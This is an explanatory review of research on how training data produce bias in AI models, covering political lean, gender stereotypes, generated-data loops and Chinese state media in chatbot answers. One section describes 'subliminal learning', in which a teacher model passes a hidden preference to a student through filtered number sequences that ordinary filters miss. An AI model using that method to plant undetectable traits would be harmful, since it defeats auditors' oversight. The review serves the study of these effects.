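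A one-to-one ratio is also not an obvious target, because the classification treats support for gender equality or environmental protection as left-leaning, and many people on the right support both. Ceron and colleagues say they are not arguing for an equal balance.

### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues scored each dataset and each model from −1 to 1 on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and policing. A dataset's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the score is 622/1,056, or 0.59. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each statement to a model in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and averaged its agreement.

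The datasets' scores and the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for Dolma 3 and the pretrained version of Olmo 3, and 0.96 for the example answers and the version trained on them. For Pythia and the Pile it was only 0.66, which is not statistically significant with eight issues. Ceron and colleagues attribute the low correlation to Pythia's many invalid answers. Five of the seven comparisons behind the average involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are far from independent.

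The correlations also depend on how the issues are worded. Agreement is the left-leaning answer on four of them, such as a larger welfare state, and the right-leaning answer on the other four, such as stricter limits on migration. A general lean to the left in both the data and the model is therefore enough to produce a high correlation, and the correlations across these eight issues may show little more than that shared lean. Suppose a dataset scores 0.4 on each of the first four issues and −0.4 on each of the others, while the model scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the first four and −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 on the others. The correlation is 0.91, although the dataset's scores don't indicate which left-leaning policies the model favours most.

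The comparison also cannot link a model specifically to its own training data. The scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, and those of Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.88. Together, these figures imply that the scores of Falcon 2 and the Pile must correlate at between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon 2's developers did not train it on the Pile. A stronger test would need datasets with clearly different politics.

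### Supreme Court cases and social issues

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more specific questions. They took 32 US Supreme Court decisions, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, about which political scientists had already surveyed the public. They searched several datasets for documents on each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the decision. They then asked eight models whether they agreed with each decision.

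The answers of two versions of an earlier Olmo model had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, their pretraining dataset, which therefore predicted about 40% and 32% of the variation in those answers (R²). Most models did not significantly match the opinions of the surveyed public. Llama 3 70B was an exception, with a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic voters. The small difference between these two correlations could be due to chance.

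These correlations are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but they may be more informative, because supporting the court is not consistently a left- or right-wing position. For post-training data, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with the models' answers, while Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation. Post-training data contains less political text than pre-training data, which would make a match on 32 specific cases harder to detect than one on eight broad issues.

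*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4. It found strong progressive leanings on social subjects such as abortion and gay rights, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues found a quite different balance on economics in RefinedWeb, where documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered supporting ones by nearly three to one. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, so the disagreement may be due more to the choice of topics and labelling method than to the text. *From Data to Model in Bias* also reports evidence, partly from further training of models, that the skew in C4 carries over into models' answers.

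### Common causes and indirect associations

In all these studies, something other than the dataset could have made the model's outputs match it. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on LAION, but it interprets prompts with part of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions that OpenAI has not published. If those have the same skew as LAION, the skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures could come from either dataset. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two.

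The rating method can also create an apparent match between a dataset and a model's outputs. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rate the documents and also tested it as one of the eight models. If its ratings of ambiguous documents lean toward the views in its own outputs, the documents will seem to match those outputs more closely than they do. Its ratings of 80 documents had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, which leaves room for this kind of error.

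Other influences make the data look less important than they are. A co-occurrence count covers only direct links, and Girrbach and colleagues point out that associations can also spread through words that often appear together. Suppose captions with the word "welder" never accompany a picture of an identifiable person. The count would show no gender skew for "welder", but if the word often appears near "workshop", and pictures of workshops mostly show men, the model may still draw welders as men. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so Girrbach and colleagues expect more progress from better measures of the data, including measures of these indirect links.

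Researchers can't see a closed model's training data, so they can only use a public dataset in its place. GPT-4o's answers on the Supreme Court cases matched three public datasets significantly better than they matched the views of the people surveyed, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. Large web datasets resemble one another so closely that the match would appear whether OpenAI had used those three or others like them.

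## Experiments that change the training data

To test whether training data produced a bias, researchers change one feature of the data, hold everything else fixed, train the model again and check whether its output changes. A match between a dataset and a model's outputs can't show that the data produced the bias, because the two could have a common cause.

OpenAI trained an image model with and without its safety filter on the training data. Few outside researchers can afford to do this with a large model. It costs less to change the data for only part of the training, as researchers did when they trained a model further on Chinese state media.

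### Repeating a stretch of training

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure for going back to an earlier point in pretraining, editing the text that came next and retraining the model on the edited text. It treats a feature of the data as a cause if changing it in a controlled way measurably changes what the model does, even if the feature isn't the only cause and the bias doesn't disappear.

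To repeat a stretch of training, researchers need the dataset with its documents in their original order, so that the new copy of the model gets the same text at every step apart from the edits. They need checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saved during training, to start from. They also need the optimizer state, a record of recent adjustments that the training program uses to decide how far to move each parameter next. Without it, the new copy would drift away from the original for reasons unrelated to the edits.

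The Allen Institute publishes all of this for Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Even so, Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training on identical text. They attribute the variation to how training divides the work among many processors. To account for it, they ran each version of an experiment several times and compared the averages.

### Swapping pronouns in Olmo 2

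To study gender bias, they used WinoBias, a test of 783 sentence pairs. One sentence reads "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and its partner replaces "she" with "he". The model must identify which profession the pronoun refers to. The answer is the same for both sentences, so a model that gets only one right is probably relying on a stereotype. They measured bias as the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't.

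The experiment had five steps:

1. Choose the sentence pairs that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one.
2. Search a batch of training text for documents that mention the professions in question.
3. Change every stereotypical pronoun in those documents, so that "he" becomes "she" in documents that mention a mostly male profession.
4. Return to the checkpoint before that batch and train on the edited text.
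5. Compare the result with copies retrained on the original text.

The last step matters because of how the first step chose the pairs. At the checkpoint used to choose them, the gap between the two pronouns is 100 points by definition. Some pairs will have qualified by luck, so the gap would probably shrink after any retraining, even on unchanged text.

Nadkarni and colleagues did this for Olmo 2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters, and treated mostly male and mostly female professions separately.

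| Model | Stereotype | Sentence pairs | Documents edited, % | Tokens edited, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Male | 82 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 billion | Female | 91 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | Male | 29 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 7 billion | Female | 18 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The edits reduced the gap in all four cases. The smaller model started out more biased, and its bias fell further. The larger model's results come from so few pairs that one changed answer moves its accuracy by three to six points, but it is reassuring that all four results are in the same direction.

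This is good evidence that pronouns near a profession's name help cause the bias, and it took changing fewer than 1% of tokens. It is weaker evidence of what a realistic correction would achieve, because the edits made all the pronouns the same gender instead of balancing them. Documents mentioning developers, for example, contained "she" and no "he". Many of those pronouns also referred to someone other than the developer, since the search required only that both words appear in the same document.

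The retraining took place early in pretraining, and later text with the usual pronouns might restore the stereotype. In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Biderman and colleagues swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in the pretraining of Pythia. Nadkarni and colleagues say their own results confirm that this reduces bias. The timing may affect the size of the result, because data used later in training have more influence on a model's behaviour, according to *Position*. A developer who can edit only some of the text might therefore do better to start with the text used last.

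### What the matching documents leave unexplained

Searching the training data for documents that contain two words is a crude way to find out why a model associates them. Nadkarni and colleagues used facts, which are easier to trace than stereotypes, to test how much this kind of search misses. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France should have been trained on documents that mention both "Paris" and "France".

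Researchers chose facts that Olmo 2 had just learned, went back to the preceding batch of text and replaced every document that mentioned both names in a fact (0.5 to 4.7% of the documents) with an unrelated one. After retraining, the model did worse on those facts, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 points more accurate than if it had always given the most common answer for that type of question. Its accuracy on other facts barely changed.

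Stopping the model from learning the facts at all required replacing every document that mentioned either name, which was 17.3 to 43.7% of the batch. The model could have learned the rest from earlier batches or through indirect associations.

A keyword search had the same limits. Nadkarni and colleagues used one to find the documents most relevant to a set of school science questions, then replaced those documents, which made up about 15% of the batch. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, still well above the 25.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The researchers also had GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, judge samples of the documents their searches had found. Only 9.8% to 61.3% of the sampled documents, depending on the test and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question.

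A developer who deletes every document that pairs "engineer" with "he" should likewise expect to weaken the stereotype without removing it. The model could still learn it from passages about programmers or machinists, or from stories in which the person who repairs the bridge always has a man's name. If the stereotype persists after the deletion, that is only weak evidence that it didn't come from the training data, because the developer may have deleted the wrong documents.

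### When classifiers exaggerate a skew

Experiments can also show when a model exaggerates a skew in its data. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, examined this in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. They took standard collections of small pictures of things such as clothes and divided the kinds of object at random into two classes. Then they inverted the colours of some pictures. This created two groups, normal and inverted, unconnected to any real prejudice.

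This let them set the skew exactly. In one of their datasets, 80% of the normal pictures and 20% of the inverted ones belonged to the first class. A classifier that assigns 85% of the normal pictures to the first class amplifies that skew by five percentage points.

The classifiers had no skew to amplify when the colours carried no information about the class, and the skew was already at its maximum when the colours determined the class completely. Between these extremes, the classifiers consistently amplified the skew, usually by more as it grew. This suggests that partly correcting a dataset can reduce both its skew and how much the model adds to it.

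Classifiers of intermediate size amplified the skew least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small ones relied on the colours because they lacked the capacity to learn much about the objects. Large ones could learn both, and may have used the colours to become more confident. The image generators in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* fit only half of this pattern, since the smallest one roughly reproduced the skew in its data instead of amplifying it.

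Amplification also depended on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Hall and colleagues tested this by blending a photograph showing the class with one showing the group, and varying which was more visible. When the group was hard to see, the classifiers reduced the skew. As the group came to dominate the picture, they began to amplify the skew. In a photograph of someone at work, the person's apparent gender is often easier to recognise than the job, so a classifier may well use gender as a shortcut. These experiments don't show whether the same explanation applies to image generators, which start from the word and produce the picture.

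### Training on generated pictures

Training data increasingly include the output of other models. Generated pictures of engineers may exaggerate the skew in the photographs their generator learned from, and a new model trained on many of them could exaggerate it further.

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing real pictures in two datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion, in steps from 0 to 100%. They used each original picture's caption as the prompt for its replacement. They trained versions of CLIP on one dataset, of about 2.8 million pictures, and programs that write captions on the other.

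The researchers expected bias to grow with the share of generated pictures in the training data, but it did so in only some tests. The gap between age groups in how well CLIP matched captions with pictures widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin did not change. Half of the results for CLIP showed no clear trend. One captioning program's score for skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 with real pictures to 3.1 with only generated ones, while another's was 2.2 in both cases.

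Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The real datasets were already so skewed that the generated pictures may have added little. One dataset's test set, for example, had 2,231 pictures of people labelled white and 16 of people labelled Middle Eastern. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have left the new models with less to learn about gender and age. A better image generator would remove this second effect.

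The choice of prompts may be just as important. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplified bias far less when prompted with captions from its training data than with short prompts. Chen and colleagues used full captions, which probably kept much of the original mix of people. Users who post generated pictures online often don't specify the person's gender in their prompts, so a web full of their pictures could have a larger effect than Chen and colleagues found.

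### Five rounds of machine-written biographies

A newer text experiment did find more bias, though the increase was uneven. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training text for the next round. The process ran for five rounds.

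They produced the new text in two ways. The model either completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, writing about half of the text, or wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. In each round, they tried both training the same model further and starting again from the original model.

To measure bias, they showed each model real biographies and had it choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The score rises with the gap in the model's accuracy between men and women in the same profession.

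| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Completions, restarted model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, restarted model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

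The gap grew in the first round under all four methods, while the model's score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' main claim that bias can worsen before a model shows obvious damage. They also point out that the model became better at predicting its training text, but a growing share of that text was its own output, so the improvement doesn't show that it still handled human writing well.

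The apparent recovery in the second row came as the model was losing its abilities. By round 5, its score on the knowledge test had fallen from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, and it recognised professions less accurately. A model that can no longer tell a nurse from a physician has less room to favour one gender. Changes of more than four points between rounds also suggest that chance played a part. Training on the real biographies had already raised the bias score from 10.3 to 13.2, so machine-written text is not the only thing that can raise it.

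Developers usually mix machine-written text with human text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the proportions and found that inherited bias made models worse at tasks directly related to that bias. They tried three remedies, and the best one depended on the task and the type of bias.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

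In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that don't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. A preference passed on this way would be harder for an auditor to find than the bias in a biography that calls every nurse "she."

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt telling it, for example, that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. Researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining replies. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal.

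In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, which used wolves instead of cats, training on 10,000 number sequences raised the share of the student model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

An invented model with only two parameters, *p* and *q*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for wolves equals *p*, and the numbers it writes depend on *p* + *q*. Both parameters start at zero in the teacher and the student. The teacher's *p* then rises to 1, which gives it a preference for wolves and also raises its numbers by 1. The student trains only on those numbers, so training raises its *p* + *q* to 1. Both parameters rise equally, so each ends at 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for wolves, although its training data didn't mention animals.

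The student's design also matters in this example. If the student's numbers depended on *q* − *p* instead, matching the teacher would raise *q* to 0.5 and lower *p* to −0.5, and the student would come to dislike wolves. Cloud and colleagues' theory similarly relies on the teacher and the student starting from the same parameters, and they found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

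### When the transfer fails

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that condition with small open models. They trained students under many settings and compared them with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase in those cases.

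| Teacher and student | Students above every control, % | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one Olmo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible, but usually much weaker when the student learns from numbers. In Pythia, the strongest examples often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. These students acquired the preference more consistently, and sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. This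 is partly because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none.

The transfer can fail for other reasons too. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was weak or absent when that set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training a whole model, so doing that doesn't always prevent the transfer.

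The system prompt also matters. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was given the same system prompt as in training, and with no system prompt it mentioned them in only 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found no transfer with Meta's Llama 3.1 and conclude that the effect is fragile. That is reasonable for number sequences, but Tang and colleagues point to other work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that researchers had filtered.

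Most of this research concerns animals, so it is not direct evidence about social bias. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer, finding that numbers from an unrelated visual task could pass on preferences for certain faces as well as animals, though the strength of the effect varied between preferences and models. For one animal, the share of choices rose from 30.5% in the control student to 40.4%.

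### What the origin of data can reveal

Suppose a developer buys two sets of arithmetic exercises that look alike, one written by people and the other by a chatbot that, when asked, openly gives worse assessments of job applicants from a certain region. A filter that searches for insults or place names will pass both sets. A provenance record would show that the second set came from the chatbot, and the developer could then test the chatbot itself, where the bias is easy to measure.

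The exercises may contain a trace of the bias, but not one that a reader would notice. Tang and colleagues made random sequences that matched only how often the Pythia teacher used each number. These still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference, although the share was only 5 to 36% for Olmo. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions a method that recovers the teacher's hidden preference from the data, and presents another that finds it in the student's altered parameters. Developers may therefore be able to detect the bias, but they need specialised tools, and the second method works only after they have trained the model.

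A useful record of machine-written data would list the model that wrote the data, its version, its system prompt and its base model. The base model matters because a student built on the same one is at greatest risk of picking up the teacher's bias. A developer worried about that bias could choose a different base model for the student, which would reduce the risk from number-like data but not remove it.

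*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes developed a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, so even testing the teacher can miss a student's bias, and an auditor should check for related biases too. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of a preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher remained about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. A full account of machine-written data would therefore have to include the training data of the model that wrote it, which most companies don't publish.

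### What share of women should the data contain?

All these experiments change the training data and measure the effect. A developer who wants women to appear in 30% of the generated pictures of engineers has to work in the other direction, from the desired result to the data that would produce it. *Position* describes this problem as unsolved.

Here is how an answer might work. Suppose that training raises the odds of drawing a woman to some power *k*:

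output odds = (data odds)^*k*

The odds for a share of 30% are 30/70, or 0.43. If *k* is 1.5, a model trained on a dataset with 30% women produces pictures with only 22% women. By the same equation, the developer needs about 36% women in the data to get 30% in the output.

Nobody knows *k* in advance, or whether any formula this simple holds. A developer could estimate it by training several small models on different mixes. But if *k* is 1.5 for the small models and 2 for the large one, the dataset with 36% women will lead the large model to produce only 24%. There is reason to expect such a change, because Hall and colleagues found that amplification in their classifiers varied with model size and over the course of training. Captions, later training and the wording of prompts could also shift the result, and the right mix for engineers may be wrong for nurses.

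Developers can already use smaller models to predict a large model's average penalty in pretraining, a measure of its overall performance, fairly well. *Position* argues that researchers should try to do the same for bias. A convincing test would be to predict the share of women in a large model's pictures before training it, and then count them. Until such predictions work, a developer who wants a particular share has to train the model, count, adjust the data and pay for the training again.

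## How state media in training data reach a model's answers

Retraining a model can show that a certain kind of text changes its answers, but not whether a commercial chatbot learned from that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a training experiment with audits of data and outputs. Their six studies, five of them about China, trace government-written news from the newspapers that print it to the answers ChatGPT and Claude give.

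China suits this work because outsiders can trace some of its state media control. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies send newspapers scripts to print. Earlier research identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed such scripts, in both commercial and party newspapers. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call the two collections "state-coordinated media".

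### Scripted news in an open dataset

The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The researchers compared its 189 million Chinese documents with the two news collections and counted a match when a pair shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those just above the cut-off, one saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

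About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned soccer or the weather, but ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Training documents about the government are therefore the most likely to contain the government's wording.

These documents typically share just a passage or some official phrasing with a state news article, and many are web pages that combine unrelated material. Only 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

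*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026), the researchers' own summary for general readers, reports that state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in the training data studied. For that figure, the researchers counted passages matching the news on any website but counted Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site, missing copies elsewhere. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the news, the ratio fell to about 12.

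### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their models. A model that has seen a phrase many times can sometimes recite it. The researchers picked about 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most typical of state-coordinated media, and the same number that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models continued it with nearly the same words as the original.

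The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Memorisation explains this better than guessing, because the state phrases should have been harder to guess. In a sample of Chinese web text, 6.5% of the state openings had only one ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

This is good evidence that the companies' training data contained the wording. But we can infer little from it about how much state media the data contained or where the wording came from, because a model can also learn a slogan from a critical essay that quotes it.

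### Training a model on scripted news

Only the third study changed the training data. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, without documents that resembled state-coordinated media

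The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then trained each copy to answer questions, using the same set of example answers, almost all in English. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version trained without the extra Chinese text.

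After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. This percentage doesn't measure how far the answers shifted, but some shifted a long way. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model answered that China is a democratic country, whereas the copy trained on general web text still called it autocratic.

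All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the strongest effect. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is more informative, because both came from state-controlled media and covered broadly similar subjects.

The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model was trained on them last and later text tends to have more influence. The effect also weakened when the researchers translated the example answers into Chinese, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size in a commercial model is unknown.

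Scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed the answers to questions in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese, and smaller in English. The researchers could therefore test whether closed models gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, as they predicted would happen if those models had learned from similar material.

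### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. They saw both answers in the same language, so they didn't know which was which. For questions about China, they chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, although they leaned clearly one way or the other on some of those questions.

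The researchers then repeated the test on four models, with a language model as the judge.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China, % |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |

For both companies, the more capable model had the larger gap. A judge from the same company rated each model, which could have biased the results, but correcting them with human ratings barely changed them. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. This is consistent with the models having absorbed the Chinese government's view of its friends, though ordinary Chinese writers may share that view.

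For the fifth study, the researchers used questions from real users instead of their own. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

WildChat also shows how such answers might spread. In a sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 29 wanted an answer to a question. Some people who read the result may not know that a chatbot wrote it, let alone that its wording may come from a government script.

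### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap between Chinese and English, similar gaps should appear in other countries with controlled media. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Vietnam and Poland. No single government controls most of the press in a language spoken across many countries, such as Spanish.

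Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the OpenAI models tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language.

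When the researchers asked about the United States instead, the link with press freedom generally disappeared. If models were just blander or more polite in languages they know less well, such as Turkmen, they should also be kinder to other countries in those languages. Models did, however, favour China somewhat more in the languages of less free countries. Using Spanish instead of English as the comparison language gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on a peculiarity of English.

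This is still a correlation among 37 countries, only ten of which are in the index's two lowest categories. Countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including how much their people publish online. The models were out of date by the time the paper appeared, but Good Authority reports that the researchers repeated the comparison in 38 countries with GPT-5.5, which is several generations newer, and found the same pattern.

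### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in post-training could produce a gap between languages even if state media had no influence. A developer might hire Chinese-speaking raters who prefer gentler answers about China, or might train its model to discuss governments critically mainly in English. The Llama experiment rules out this explanation for Llama, because every copy had the same post-training, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can rule it out for their models. Post-training is a less plausible explanation for the link with press freedom across 37 countries, unless raters from each country had absorbed the views of its media.

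Developers can also influence a model's answers directly, in ways that have little to do with language. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, whether in Chinese or in English. Comparing a model's answers in different languages cannot reveal a slant that it has in every language.

The gap could also arise because people who write in Chinese have a better opinion of China's government than people who write in English. The general web text in the Llama experiment gives this some support, since it also made answers more favourable. But that text came from a censored internet, so it doesn't show what people would have written freely. The gap also doesn't show which answer is more accurate. English-language writing about China has its own slants, which could explain part of the difference.

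Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could have other explanations, but argue that the influence of state media on training data best explains all six together. It is reasonable to conclude that this influence exists, but how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media is still unknown, because only the companies could retrain those models without it. Good Authority adds that the researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models.

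Official sources other than propaganda may also shape models' answers. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies do. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its message consistently and uses a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

### State media from 136 countries

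*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how common state media are in training data worldwide. The researchers took a list of state-owned and state-funded outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much governments control each outlet. They then extracted every page from those outlets' websites in the open corpora FineWeb and FineWeb-2, a total of 118 million pages in 114 languages.

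"State media" here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, which State Media Monitor classes as independent. The share of English state-media pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These percentages exclude private newspapers and broadcasters, so they don't measure how much of all the news in the data governments control. All state media together made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025.

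Multiplying these figures gives a clearer picture of what changed.

| Share of all English pages, % | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-controlled outlets | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Independent state-funded outlets | 0.22 | 0.01 |

State-controlled outlets make up only slightly more of the data than they did in 2013, while independent outlets have almost disappeared. The number of state-controlled pages more than doubled in 2016. Then, starting in 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers barring web crawlers. They infer this from the page counts, but it fits the rise in crawler bans among news sites that Longpre and colleagues documented.

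Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which affects their figures. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. The agency supplied most of the American pages, and the United States had more English pages than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the state-controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but Li and colleagues' final figure depends partly on the reclassification.

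State media matter more in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share can come from broadcasters independent of government control, which supply all the pages counted in Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7% of the total) and Māori (6.8%). It may also reflect more than one government. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, has long published in Uyghur and gives a very different account of Uyghur life from China's state media.

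For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two teams used different corpora and lists of sources, but much of the difference probably comes from how they counted. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while most of the matches in CulturaX were on other sites. Counting by web address can therefore miss most of the places where a government's words appear.

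Page counts also reflect how much each government publishes. Li and colleagues analysed about 216,000 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. A Russian article described Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one described Russia as having annexed it. If a model were trained only on these articles, the Russian account would appear far more often in its training data, regardless of which account is right.

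### Retrieval and disputed territories

State media can also influence an answer through retrieval, without any training. Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. They changed only the documents that the system retrieved.

One version of the system retrieved only state media from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian retrieved articles from Russian outlets. Another searched the state media of all the claimants together. The researchers tried each version with the outlets' English articles, which mostly address foreigners, and with articles in the national languages.

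They measured geopolitical bias by comparing the models' answers with a reference answer based on Wikipedia. If a model agrees with the reference 80% of the time in the language of the country that controls the territory and 40% of the time in the other claimants' languages, its bias score is (80 − 40)/40, or 100%. With English articles from one country at a time, the score exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the national languages had a weaker effect. Governments may push their claims harder when they address foreigners, or models may be more easily influenced by English text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

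When the system searched all the claimants' media together, the models' answers varied less between languages but agreed least with the reference answers. Combining one-sided sources therefore made the models more consistent without making them more accurate. The accuracy measure favours Wikipedia, because the reference answers also came from it. Retrieving from Wikipedia improved the score in seven of eight tests, while retrieving from state media lowered it in eight of sixteen and raised it in two.

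This experiment gives more direct evidence than the audits of closed models, because the researchers chose the documents and could see the answers change. But it used fairly old models and tested only one kind of question.

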